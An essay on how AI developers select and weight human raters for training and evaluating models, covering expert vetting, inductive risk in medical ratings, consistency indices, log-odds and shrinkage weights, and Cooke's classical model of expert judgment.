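### What the rating is for

When ratings are meant to extend the developers' judgement, raters should answer as the developers would if they had time to read everything, so the best raters are those who imitate the developers well. Developers can test candidates against answers they have labelled themselves, drop those whose answers differ too much, and overrule any rating they disagree with. Knowledge the developers lack, such as a pharmacist's, is no advantage unless the developers want whatever answer is true. In that case, Coyne says,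 they should choose raters for their ability to find the truth.

When ratings serve as evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, a developer should give priority to people who know the subject and may exclude everyone else. If the question is about public opinion, such as whether most people would find a song lyric offensive, the evaluators should be a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging what the public thinks.

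Ratings that carry authority bind the developer because of who the raters are, much as a legislature's vote binds even people who think it is mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a single rater could have this authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions.

| Role of the rating | Who qualifies | How to check raters | How to combine ratings |
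|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the developers' judgement | People who judge as the developers would | Compare with the developers' own labels, or measure agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Measure agreement between raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good readers of opinion | Avoid both checks | Keep the proportions, such as 60 to 40 |
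| Authority on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | Avoid both checks | Depends on what is fair |

Neither check is appropriate for opinion or authority, because disagreement there doesn't mean the work was poor. If the public is split on a lyric, a good sample will be split too.

Agreement among experts is a weak test of their factual knowledge, since they can share a mistake. It is better to compare their ratings with right answers from a drug reference or a later laboratory result. Coyne associates fixed answers with the developers' own judgement because developers usually write them, but these answers come from other sources.

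Coyne warns against selecting raters for one role and presenting them in another. A company might remove the doctors who disagree with its staff, then say that independent doctors approved its model's answers. The doctors would then appear partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the company had kept control of the result. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

The roles can be hard to tell apart in practice. Coyne classifies jury learning, in which a developer fills each seat of a simulated jury, as an exercise of authority. But a jury chosen this way is not random or necessarily representative, so its authority is doubtful by Coyne's own criteria.

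### Facts and acceptable risk in one medical answer

Suppose a user who takes a blood-pressure drug asks about ibuprofen for a bad back, and the model replies that a two-day course is fine if the user's kidneys are healthy. A rater has to judge how likely this is to harm such a person, and whether two days of less pain are worth that risk.

Let $p$ be the probability of harm, $H$ how bad the harm would be, and $B$ how much the relief is worth. On a simple view, the advice is acceptable when

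$$pH < B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{B}{H}.$$

Suppose two people agree on every fact about ibuprofen, including that the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. The one who considers the harm 500 times as bad as the pain should take the drug, because 1/1,000 is less than 1/500, but the one who considers the harm 2,000 times as bad should not.

A pharmacist's training is good evidence about $p$, which justifies giving their judgement of $p$ extra weight, but it is much weaker evidence about $B/H$. Pharmacists have seen or read about kidney injuries, so they know something about $H$, but so do people who have had one. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that social position affects what people can know, to argue that those exposed to a harm can often anticipate it better than outsiders. That would give some patients a claim to extra weight too, but it would not give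 one to a random member of the public, whose claim rests on being part of a representative group.

The developer also has a stake, since its reputation suffers if the advice goes wrong. Coyne counts this and the need for somebody to remain accountable for harm as some reason to let the developer's judgement prevail, though neither helps determine whether the pharmacology is right.

The division between fact and risk is less clean than the formula suggests. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw on a problem that philosophers of science call inductive risk. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects it must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If $C_1$ is the cost of passing a false claim and $C_2$ the cost of rejecting a true one, a rater should mark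 a claim as accurate only when the probability $q$ that it is true satisfies

$$q > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}.$$

Two pharmacists might both be 90% sure that the two-day advice is correct. The first thinks that accepting a dangerous claim is 4 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, so her threshold is 80% and she marks the answer accurate. The second thinks it is 19 times as bad, so his threshold is 95% and he marks it inaccurate. They give different labels even though they have the same knowledge. A reward model trained on those labels would also learn the pharmacists' attitudes to risk, and giving a pharmacist's labels more weight would increase the influence of both their knowledge and their attitude to risk.

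A developer can reduce this problem by asking experts for probabilities and having someone else set the threshold. The experts' values will still have some influence, because they choose which harms to consider, but fewer of their value judgments will go unnoticed.

Coyne recommends something similar for training as a whole: developers should split ratings into separate dimensions and collect each from the raters suited to it. One way to do this is to train two reward models, each with its own rater weights, and add their scores:

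$$r(x,y) = \alpha\, r_{\text{fact}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{risk}}(x,y).$$

The pharmacist could then have a weight of 10 in the data for $r_{\text{fact}}$ and 1 in the data for $r_{\text{risk}}$. Somebody must still choose $\alpha$, the importance of accuracy relative to caution. Coyne acknowledges this difficulty but replies that every reward already contains such a choice, deliberate or not. Training more reward models also costs more.

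### When experience produces expertise

Giving some evaluators' ratings more weight on factual questions is justified only if those evaluators know more, and experience doesn't always produce knowledge. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked in opposing traditions, one that documents errors in human judgement and one that studies how skilled professionals make decisions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

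Weather forecasters can learn well from experience because the next day's weather shows whether they were right. A hospital doctor who prescribes a drug and sees the patient's blood results the next morning can learn in the same way, but a doctor who gives advice by telephone and never hears from the patient again can't, even after 30 years. Years in a profession are therefore little reason to trust an evaluator unless the work gave feedback on the kind of question the model is answering.

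Some subjects may have no experts in this sense. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* found that specialists in animal cognition interpreted anecdotes about clever animal behaviour no better than laypeople did. It concludes that nobody is strictly an expert at explaining an animal's mind from an anecdote. The specialists surely knew more about animals, but they had nothing in the stories to test that knowledge against.

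Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and raters do not always have to rely on intuition. GDPval's graders, for example, spent over an hour on a typical comparison. With that much time, a pharmacist can look up a drug interaction she has never seen in practice. The conditions matter more for panels that ask for quick verdicts and for questions whose answers cannot be looked up.

### Credentials and the opinion of peers

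Organisers usually choose experts by credentials or by asking people in the field whom they respect. Both methods take little effort. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested how well they predict the accuracy of experts' judgements.

The team ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, ranging from relative novices to researchers with up to 50 years' experience. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions about the workshop's topic. The team measured each person's status by the average rating from their peers.

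Each group then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers knew from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. Participants estimated quantities and probabilities, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were. They answered alone, saw everyone's estimates, usually discussed the differences, and answered again in private.

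Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Across the workshops, correlations between self-ratings and peer ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even where most participants had never met. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. But none of the correlations between peer rating and accuracy was statistically significant. For the final answers, they ranged from 0.47, with higher-rated people more accurate, to 0.12 in the opposite direction.

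Status may still be related to accuracy. The groups had between 13 and 25 members, so only a fairly strong relationship could have reached significance, and scores based on so few questions are noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. In nine of the 12 correlations across both rounds, higher-status people tended to be more accurate. The unweighted average correlation for the final round is about 0.2, which would account for roughly 4% of the variation in accuracy. If the true correlation is near that, giving a famous specialist five times the weight of an ordinary one would be very hard to justify.

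*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results from 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age, employer and previous experience giving expert advice on the reef made no clear difference to performance. There was some evidence that the 54 who had published at least one technical report or peer-reviewed paper were better calibrated (their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right) than the 22 who had not. This modestly supports a publication requirement like the one SciArena set for its first voters, but not ranking voters by how much they have published.

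Credentials are better for separating specialists from the public than for ranking specialists against each other. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts generally estimated facts in their own field more accurately than laypeople did. A pharmacy degree is therefore a reasonable requirement for joining a panel on drug interactions, but a poor basis for giving one pharmacist's ratings more weight than another's.

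People's own claims to expertise are even weaker evidence of it. In the second study of *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, 32 participants, about a tenth of the sample, described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, but their pooled predictions were worse than those of the whole sample.

A developer without medical training who chooses between two confident doctors faces the old philosophical problem of how a novice can tell which expert to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out criteria for doing this in an influential 2001 article. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* argues that ordinary people can't apply such criteria reliably, because the usual markers of expertise are unreliable. Universities certify knowledge but also seek funding and manage their image, and peer reviewers have interests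 and biases. A novice who knows all this may still be unable to tell whether these problems make a particular marker untrustworthy.

Unlike an ordinary patient, a large developer can pay to test prospective evaluators, but testing helps only where somebody can establish the right answers.

### Test items and track record

Burgman and colleagues found at least one consistently accurate person in every group, and concluded that testing was the only way to identify them. Developers can test raters with gold questions, whose answers are fixed in advance, before giving their judgements any weight. A track record also shows how accurate a person is, but it builds up over time, as events or further investigation show which of their earlier judgements were right.

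Experts may dislike being tested, though only one of the 124 people who attended the workshops refused to have their estimates used. Writing the test is harder than getting experts to accept it. Burgman and colleagues say it should cover the kinds of question experts will face in the real task. A test for pharmacists on a panel should therefore ask them to find errors in model answers as well as recall facts about drugs, because someone who knows the right dose may still overlook a wrong one in a fluent paragraph.

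Short tests also give unreliable results. On ten questions, a rater whose long-run accuracy is 80% has about a 12% chance of scoring six or less, while one whose long-run accuracy is 60% has about a 17% chance of scoring eight or more. Choosing raters on ten questions would therefore often select the wrong person, and computing exact weights from so few would add further error.

A test that is too easy fails to separate the most knowledgeable people from the rest. In the study that included the self-declared experts, the researchers had planned to use a knowledge questionnaire to pick out the top fifth of participants. But 116 people, more than a third of the sample, scored a perfect 14 out of 14, so the researchers had to treat them all as experts. When each of these people had one vote, their pooled predictions were exactly as accurate as the whole sample's. Knowing the basic facts about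 the subject was evidently not enough to predict better than other participants.

A real track record shows how often a person's past judgements were right. It avoids some of these problems because it measures performance on the task itself, but it takes time to build and requires outcomes that somebody can check. Publications and job titles are often called a track record too, but they don't show this.

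### Consistency without an answer key

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Weiss and Shanteau proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert must at least respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The index divides discrimination, which is how much a person's responses vary between different cases, by inconsistency, which is how much they vary between similar cases.

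Suppose a rater scores $n$ answers $m$ times each, and $x_{ij}$ is the score for answer $i$ on occasion $j$. With $\bar{x}_i$ as the rater's average for that answer and $\bar{x}$ as the average of all the scores,

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\dfrac{m}{n-1}\sum_{i}(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{n(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2}.$$

The top line is large when the rater gives different answers widely spread scores, and the bottom line is large when the rater's scores for the same answer vary from day to day.

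For example, two pharmacists might each score the same three answers twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. The first gives the answers 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. Her discrimination is 18 and her inconsistency is 0.5, so her index is 36. The second gives the same answers 5 and 7, 4 and 6, and 6 and 8. His discrimination and inconsistency are both 2, so his index is 1, about what random scoring would produce.

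Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which the index separated experts from non-experts, but a high value does not guarantee accuracy. A rater who gave every long answer a high score and every short one a low score would have an excellent index, because he would distinguish sharply between answers and score them consistently. A pharmacist who always approved the same dangerous combination would also have an excellent index. The index can help a developer find careless or confused raters, but weighting ratings in proportion to it could reward a consistent mistake.

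A rater with no skill can also reduce measured inconsistency, the index's denominator, by remembering the first score and repeating it. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in flying scenarios involving weather. The qualified pilots discriminated best, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the groups' index values didn't differ significantly.

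The researchers then tested qualified pilots again, adding a task intended to make earlier ratings harder to remember. This time the index was related to flight experience. This result is encouraging, but the second study had no novices, and flight experience is only an indirect sign of good judgement.

To use the index, a panel would need its members to rate some answers more than once, with enough time or other work in between, as SciArena did. HealthBench's labels include no repeat judgements, so the index can't be computed from them.

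### How data suppliers vet experts

Developers often buy expert ratings from companies that recruit and manage the raters. These companies have raised their requirements since OpenAI hired generalists to label answers for InstructGPT. For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed expert labellers in various fields who worked for platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier. The platforms and model developers in the study define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant subject.

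Pota reports that the platforms grant the title of expert opaquely and withdraw it arbitrarily. If so, a developer that buys "expert" ratings can't be sure what the title means, and a rater who loses it may not learn which judgements were at fault, which makes it harder to improve. A degree requirement also gives applicants a reason to claim degrees they don't have.

Interviews are good evidence of how workers experience the process, but they can't show how often platforms remove good raters, or whether some platforms use careful tests that they keep secret from workers to prevent cheating. The complaint about opacity would still be valid either way, because secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the quality of the ratings.

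Pota also questions whether the same definition of expertise suits every subject. Training on human ratings works best when reviewers can agree on one solution, as they often can in mathematics or engineering. Pota argues that the system reduces expertise to remembering facts in the humanities and social sciences, where debate is part of the work, and reduces creativity to credentials in creative fields. A doctorate in literature may qualify someone to catch a novel's wrong publication date, but it doesn't make their preference between two poems correct.

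The suppliers' own descriptions are less informative. Forum AI argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that benchmarks and rubrics are only as good as the people who develop and apply them, so it concentrates on who its evaluators are. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to the company's own choice of politicians and journalists. Eminence reflects what peers and the public think of someone, and Burgman and colleagues found that peer opinion predicted accuracy weakly at best.

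OpenAI's screening for GDPval, which included a quiz, is a stricter published example. A buyer could test a supplier's experts with its own quiz, using questions the supplier has never seen.

### The objection that expert panels empower an elite

Some people think experts should have less say, and better vetting doesn't answer them. That disagreement surfaced in the journal *Nature* after the AI researcher Vinay Chaudhri proposed a new way of testing models in October 2025. The news aggregator Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge* quotes the main passages. Chaudhri argues that exams are poor measures of what a model can do. Models have passed the demanding Chartered Financial Analyst exam and then done badly at simple tasks for entry-level analysts. He would instead have an acclaimed scholar, such as the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, interview the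 model. To pass this "Sunstein test", a model would have to cope with ambiguity and contradiction.

A letter to *Nature* replied that experts alone are not enough. Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness* quotes its warning that the proposal risks "anointing a select group of elites" as judges of whether an AI tool is trustworthy. The letter says that AI systems already reflect the goals of the few people who build and control them, and that the test would reinforce this concentration of power. But it accepts that an expert interview is a good way to check technical proficiency, so the disagreement is about trustworthiness, which includes whose interests a system serves as well as whether its answers are correct.

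Even on technical questions, one celebrated interviewer may be no more accurate than a group. In workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, the group's average estimate after discussion was about as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member, and often more so. The workshops didn't measure skill at asking follow-up questions, and Sunstein might still be better at that than a committee. But the results don't support giving the final verdict to the best-known person.

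González Barman and colleagues argue more broadly for variety among raters, because people's social positions affect what they notice and comparing several points of view exposes errors that a uniform group would miss. Primatologists, for example, long emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. During the coronavirus pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes, among others, helped expose problematic assumptions in models of the disease.

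These examples support choosing from a wider range of experts. The women who corrected primatology were trained researchers, and a retirement home manager knows things about the residents that an epidemiologist may not. Neither example shows that a random sample of the public would have found the error. González Barman and colleagues also note that raters may prefer a simple answer to a scientific question over an adequate one. This risk seems greatest among people who don't know the science.

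A representative vote can't settle whether a claim is factually wrong. Ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys, for example, doesn't depend on what the majority believes. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, shows when adding voters helps. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. When most people share a misconception, a larger and more representative panel is therefore more likely to choose the wrong answer. The votes of people who share a misconception also aren't independent, so adding more of them contributes little information.

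Rejecting expert panels wouldn't necessarily give the public more say. Someone already chooses the raters and writes their instructions, and Coyne says that leaving these decisions to a few designers also risks elitism and paternalism. Crowdworkers can't stand in for the public, because nobody chose them as a representative sample. They also lack a pharmacist's knowledge and have no claim to speak for others, as a legislature does.

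The objection is much stronger on contested political questions. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne would still have representatives of the public decide how the model should respond, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The public could decide whether the model should answer without also voting on who won.

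Forum AI's well-known experts fit neither role easily. The company chose them for their standing, so they can't claim to represent the public as a random sample might, and many of the judgements it wants from them can't be checked against a correct answer. A panel with members from opposing parties could still be useful if its aim were balance. González Barman and colleagues describe one kind of objectivity as taking a position balanced across a range of values, and politicians who disagree may be good at noticing when an answer favours the other side. For such a panel, having equal numbers from each side would matter more than weighting members individually.

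Medicine also has contested questions that can look factual, such as EVAL's question about the haemoglobin level at which a patient should receive a transfusion. The senior specialists' answers reflect evidence about what happens to patients at different levels, but also how much risk they consider acceptable and how they weigh the dangers of transfusion against those of waiting. A developer that treats the whole question as factual leaves these judgements about risk to the five specialists along with the evidence, though patients have a stake in them.

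## Setting weights from questions with known answers

When questions have known answers, a developer can measure how often a rater gets them right and turn that rate into a weight. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) gives an exact formula for the best weight when there are two answers to choose between. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) examines what happens when raters influence one another or share mistakes.

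### The best weight for a two-way choice

Suppose that either answer A or answer B is correct, and that each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Rater $i$ picks the correct answer with probability $p_i$, independently of the other raters. If A is correct, the chance that this rater votes for A is $p_i$. If B is correct, it is $1-p_i$. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Writing $x_i = 1$ for a vote for A and $x_i = -1$ for a vote for B, and taking logarithms, gives

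$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A correct} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{B correct} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the total is positive, A is more likely to be correct. Choosing by this total always selects the likelier answer, so no other rule can be right more often.

A rater who is right half the time has a weight of 0. One who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, because their vote is evidence for the other answer. Each rater's weight depends only on their own accuracy.

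An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a crowdworker who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the expert picks B and five crowdworkers pick A, the crowdworkers' combined weight is 2.03, so B wins with a 54% chance of being correct. If a sixth crowdworker also picks A, their combined weight rises to 2.43 and A wins.

Six crowdworkers are still much less useful than the expert. If each is independently right 60% of the time, all six would agree only about 5% of the time, so adding them to the expert raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%. A simple majority vote would need about 40 crowdworkers to be as accurate as the expert alone.

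Now suppose the expert's true accuracy is 75%. Her weight should be 1.10, and four of five crowdworkers can overrule her, because a vote of four to one leaves a margin of three votes, worth 1.22. The group is right if at least four crowdworkers are right, which happens 33.7% of the time. It is also right if the crowdworkers split three to two, which happens 57.6% of the time, and the expert is right:

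$$0.337 + 0.576 \times 0.75 = 0.769.$$

A developer who still gave the expert a weight of 2.20 would always follow her and be right 75% of the time, so overrating her lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Underrating an expert can lower accuracy more. If she were right 90% of the time and the developer gave her a weight of 1.10, the group would be right 85.5% of the time instead of 90%.

The exact weight often makes no difference. In this group, any weight for the expert between 0.41 and 1.22 leads to the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman's example has two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. The best weights reach 92.7%, but so does following the best two when they agree and letting the other three decide when they don't.

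The formula also applies to the ibuprofen example, in which ten crowdworkers outvoted one pharmacist. If the crowdworkers were independent and 60% accurate, she would need to be right more than 98% of the time to outvote them. But they may all have chosen answer A because of its warm, confident tone, in which case their votes are not independent. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose judgements are correlated into blocs and weighting each bloc by its accuracy as a unit. Ten crowdworkers who always made the same choice would have a combined weight of 0.41, so a pharmacist who was right 75% of the time would easily outvote them.

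These weights are for combining several people's judgements of the same pair, so they don't apply when only one person rates each pair. After combining the judgements, a developer can train on the winning answer or on the probability that it is correct. Multiplying each rating's term in the reward model's loss by a log-odds weight is a different calculation, and the proof doesn't show that it is the best one.

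### How many gold questions a weight needs

Developers can estimate a rater's accuracy by mixing gold questions into the rater's ordinary work and counting the right answers. A rater who gets 18 of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The corresponding weight lies between about 0.8 and 3.5, so one vote from this rater might count as much as anywhere from two to nearly nine crowdworkers' votes.

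If an expert answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, the interval for the weight narrows to between 1.7 and 2.7. Answering 200 questions may be practical when each judgement takes a minute, but at the pace of GDPval's graders it would take more than 200 hours per expert.

A perfect score causes a different problem. The formula gives a rater with 20 out of 20 an infinite weight, so that rater would overrule everyone else, and two such raters who disagreed would leave the total undefined. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) uses bounded weights instead because the optimal ones can cause problems in practice.

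*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses two alternatives to log-odds weights. The first weights each rater by estimated accuracy minus one half, so an expert at 90% accuracy has four times the weight of a crowdworker at 60%, instead of 5.4 times. This works with very few gold questions, but it can't take full advantage of one exceptionally good rater. The second combines each rater's score with a prior assumption about how accurate raters usually are.

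### Shrinking scores towards the group average

Statisticians call this second approach shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If a rater gets $k$ of $m$ gold questions right and the group's average accuracy is $\bar p$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\tilde p = \frac{k + s\bar p}{m + s}.$$

The number $s$ sets how strongly the average counts, as if each rater had also answered $s$ imaginary questions with average success. The weight is then $\ln\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$. With a group average of 80% and $s = 20$, the adjustment has these effects:

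| Gold questions right | Weight from the raw score | Adjusted accuracy | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.41 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 20 of 20 | Infinite | 90% | 2.20 |
| 180 of 200 | 2.20 | 89% | 2.10 |

The rater who answered 200 questions loses very little, because there is enough evidence about that person to outweigh the average.

The spread of scores within the group determines a reasonable value for $s$. If everybody's true accuracy were 80%, luck alone would give scores on 20 questions a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 12.3 points, the raters differ in true accuracy, and $s$ should be about 20. If it is 9 or less, the test provides no evidence that anyone is better than anyone else, so $s$ should be very large, which gives everybody nearly the same weight.

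The developer also has to decide which group's average to use, and credentials can help. Each evaluator's score should shrink towards the average for their own group, such as pharmacists or crowdworkers.

Berend and Kontorovich compared the methods in simulations with panels of five. In one set, they drew each member's accuracy at random from 0 to 100%. Weights computed directly from raw scores needed about 60 test questions per person before they beat the simpler rule of weighting each person by accuracy minus one half. Shrinkage did best throughout, but its prior exactly matched how the simulation generated the members, so a developer who guesses the group average badly would gain less.

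### Cooke's classical model

The largest body of evidence on performance weights comes from risk analysis, where experts estimate quantities that nobody has measured yet. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model for this. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and the volcano on Montserrat.

Experts first answer seed questions, which are gold questions whose answers the analysts know or will learn but the experts don't yet know. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. For each question, experts give a middle estimate, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

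The model scores each expert in two ways. The first, statistical accuracy or calibration, measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the results. The three estimates create four intervals, into which the truth should fall 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score is the p-value from a test of whether the results fit these percentages. If the truth falls in each of the two middle intervals five times on ten questions, the score is about 0.55. If it falls below the low value three times and above the high value three times, the expert was much too confident, and the score is about 0.002.

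Informativeness measures how concentrated the estimates are compared with a spread across the whole plausible range. An expert who always says "between zero and a million" may never be wrong, but the answers are of little use. The weight for expert $k$ is proportional to the product of the two scores:

$$w_k \propto C_k I_k \ \text{ if } C_k \ge c, \qquad w_k = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $C_k$ is statistical accuracy, $I_k$ is informativeness and $c$ is a cutoff. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions, then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

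Calibration mostly determines an expert's weight because it varies far more than informativeness. If both experts in the example passed the cutoff, the overconfident one would need to be about 300 times as informative as the other to have the same weight. Many real experts score poorly on calibration. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015.

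A panel that chooses between model answers needs members who pick the right one, and these are not always the members with the best-calibrated probabilities. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) inadvertently shows this with an example of two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when the probability is higher, it always does. Cooke's measure favours the first forecaster, because their forecasts are equally informative and the second one's percentages are badly wrong. But if each had to say only "rain" or "no rain", the first would be right 75% of the time and the second every time, so log-odds weights would favour the second.

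### Whether performance weights work on new questions

Performance weights should do well on the seed questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in all but one of 33 studies. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, tested whether the advantage holds on other questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

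Cooke replied that this test is biased because removing a question raises the relative weight of experts who answered it badly, and the panel must then answer that same question using the new weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts, one who puts the chance of heads at 80% and one who puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both should have the same weight, so the panel gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second one's weight, which lowers the panel's probability for the removed tail to 32%.

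Cooke instead divided the seed questions in 13 larger studies into halves, set weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, but the two comparisons within a study are not independent because they used the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, equal weights won both in two, and each method won one comparison in the remaining two. The results still favour performance weights, but with weaker statistical support than 20 wins in 26 suggests.

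Later tests set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions and repeated this for every choice of questions to leave out. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

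The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. On the held-out questions, statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so the loss was modest. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the weighted panels were about twice as informative. People who need a precise estimate will value the narrower ranges more than people who mainly want to avoid overconfidence.

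Asking experts about their uncertainty improved the panel's combined estimates more than performance weighting did. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the answers to seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equally weighted combination of their full distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of a performance-weighted combination. Performance weights therefore reduced errors by only about 12% relative to equal weights, and the comparison favoured them because it used the same questions that set the weights.

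### The case for equal weights

Equal weights need no gold questions and don't give extra influence to a rater who scored well by luck. They are also optimal when raters are similar enough in accuracy. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when the log-odds rule and a simple majority give the same result. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the optimal rule is to follow only the most accurate one. If the first person's accuracy rises to 65%, the optimal rule is a simple majority vote.

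The choice between those two rules changes the group's accuracy by less than three percentage points. To choose reliably, a developer would have to distinguish a rater who is right 55% of the time from one who is right 65% of the time, and estimating such a rate to within five points takes about 370 gold questions. Most panels would do better to give similar experts equal votes and spend the money on more ratings.

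Cooke's studies show that weights set from a short test can do poorly on new questions. One study, based in San Diego, had eight experts and ten seed questions. Performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.36 on the questions used to set the weights. On held-out questions, performance weights did worse than equal weights, however many questions the researchers used to set them. Across all 33 studies, the weights were unstable until researchers used about 70% of the seed questions to set them.

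*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) objected that two critics, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, had ignored the public data on expert performance. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe responded that only experiments can determine whether unequal weights are useful. They have a point, because Cooke and his collaborators produced much of the evidence from studies designed for other purposes. But critics can't dismiss the differences between experts as luck. When Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, the differences in performance were much larger in the real panels than in the scrambled ones.

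A developer can run the same kind of test on its own panel by using 80% of its gold questions to set raters' weights, then comparing weighted and equal votes on the rest. It can keep equal votes unless the weights clearly help. The case for unequal weights is strongest when raters' accuracy varies widely, as it might between pharmacists and crowdworkers, and weakest among pharmacists with similar scores.

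### Where gold answers fall short

Errors in the gold answers lower the best raters' weights the most. Suppose 10% of the gold answers are wrong, and raters' mistakes are independent of those errors. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time will match the gold answer only 86% of the time, so her weight falls from 2.94 to 1.82. A crowdworker who is right 60% of the time will match it 58% of the time, so his weight falls only from 0.41 to 0.32. However, a rater who shares the question writer's misconceptions could get a perfect score.

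Developers can reduce this risk by having several specialists write the answers independently and by investigating questions that high scorers often get "wrong".

Gold questions may also be easier than real work, since questions with undisputed answers are the simplest to write and check. An expert might score 90% on the test but be right only 75% of the time on real answers, the same overestimate that lost 1.9 points in the earlier example. Crowdworkers who also score 90% will get the same weight as the expert, even if they are right only 60% of the time in practice. Taking gold questions from real disputed cases, once someone has established the answer, makes the test more realistic. Even then, raters who recognise the gold questions may try harder on them than on the rest of their work.

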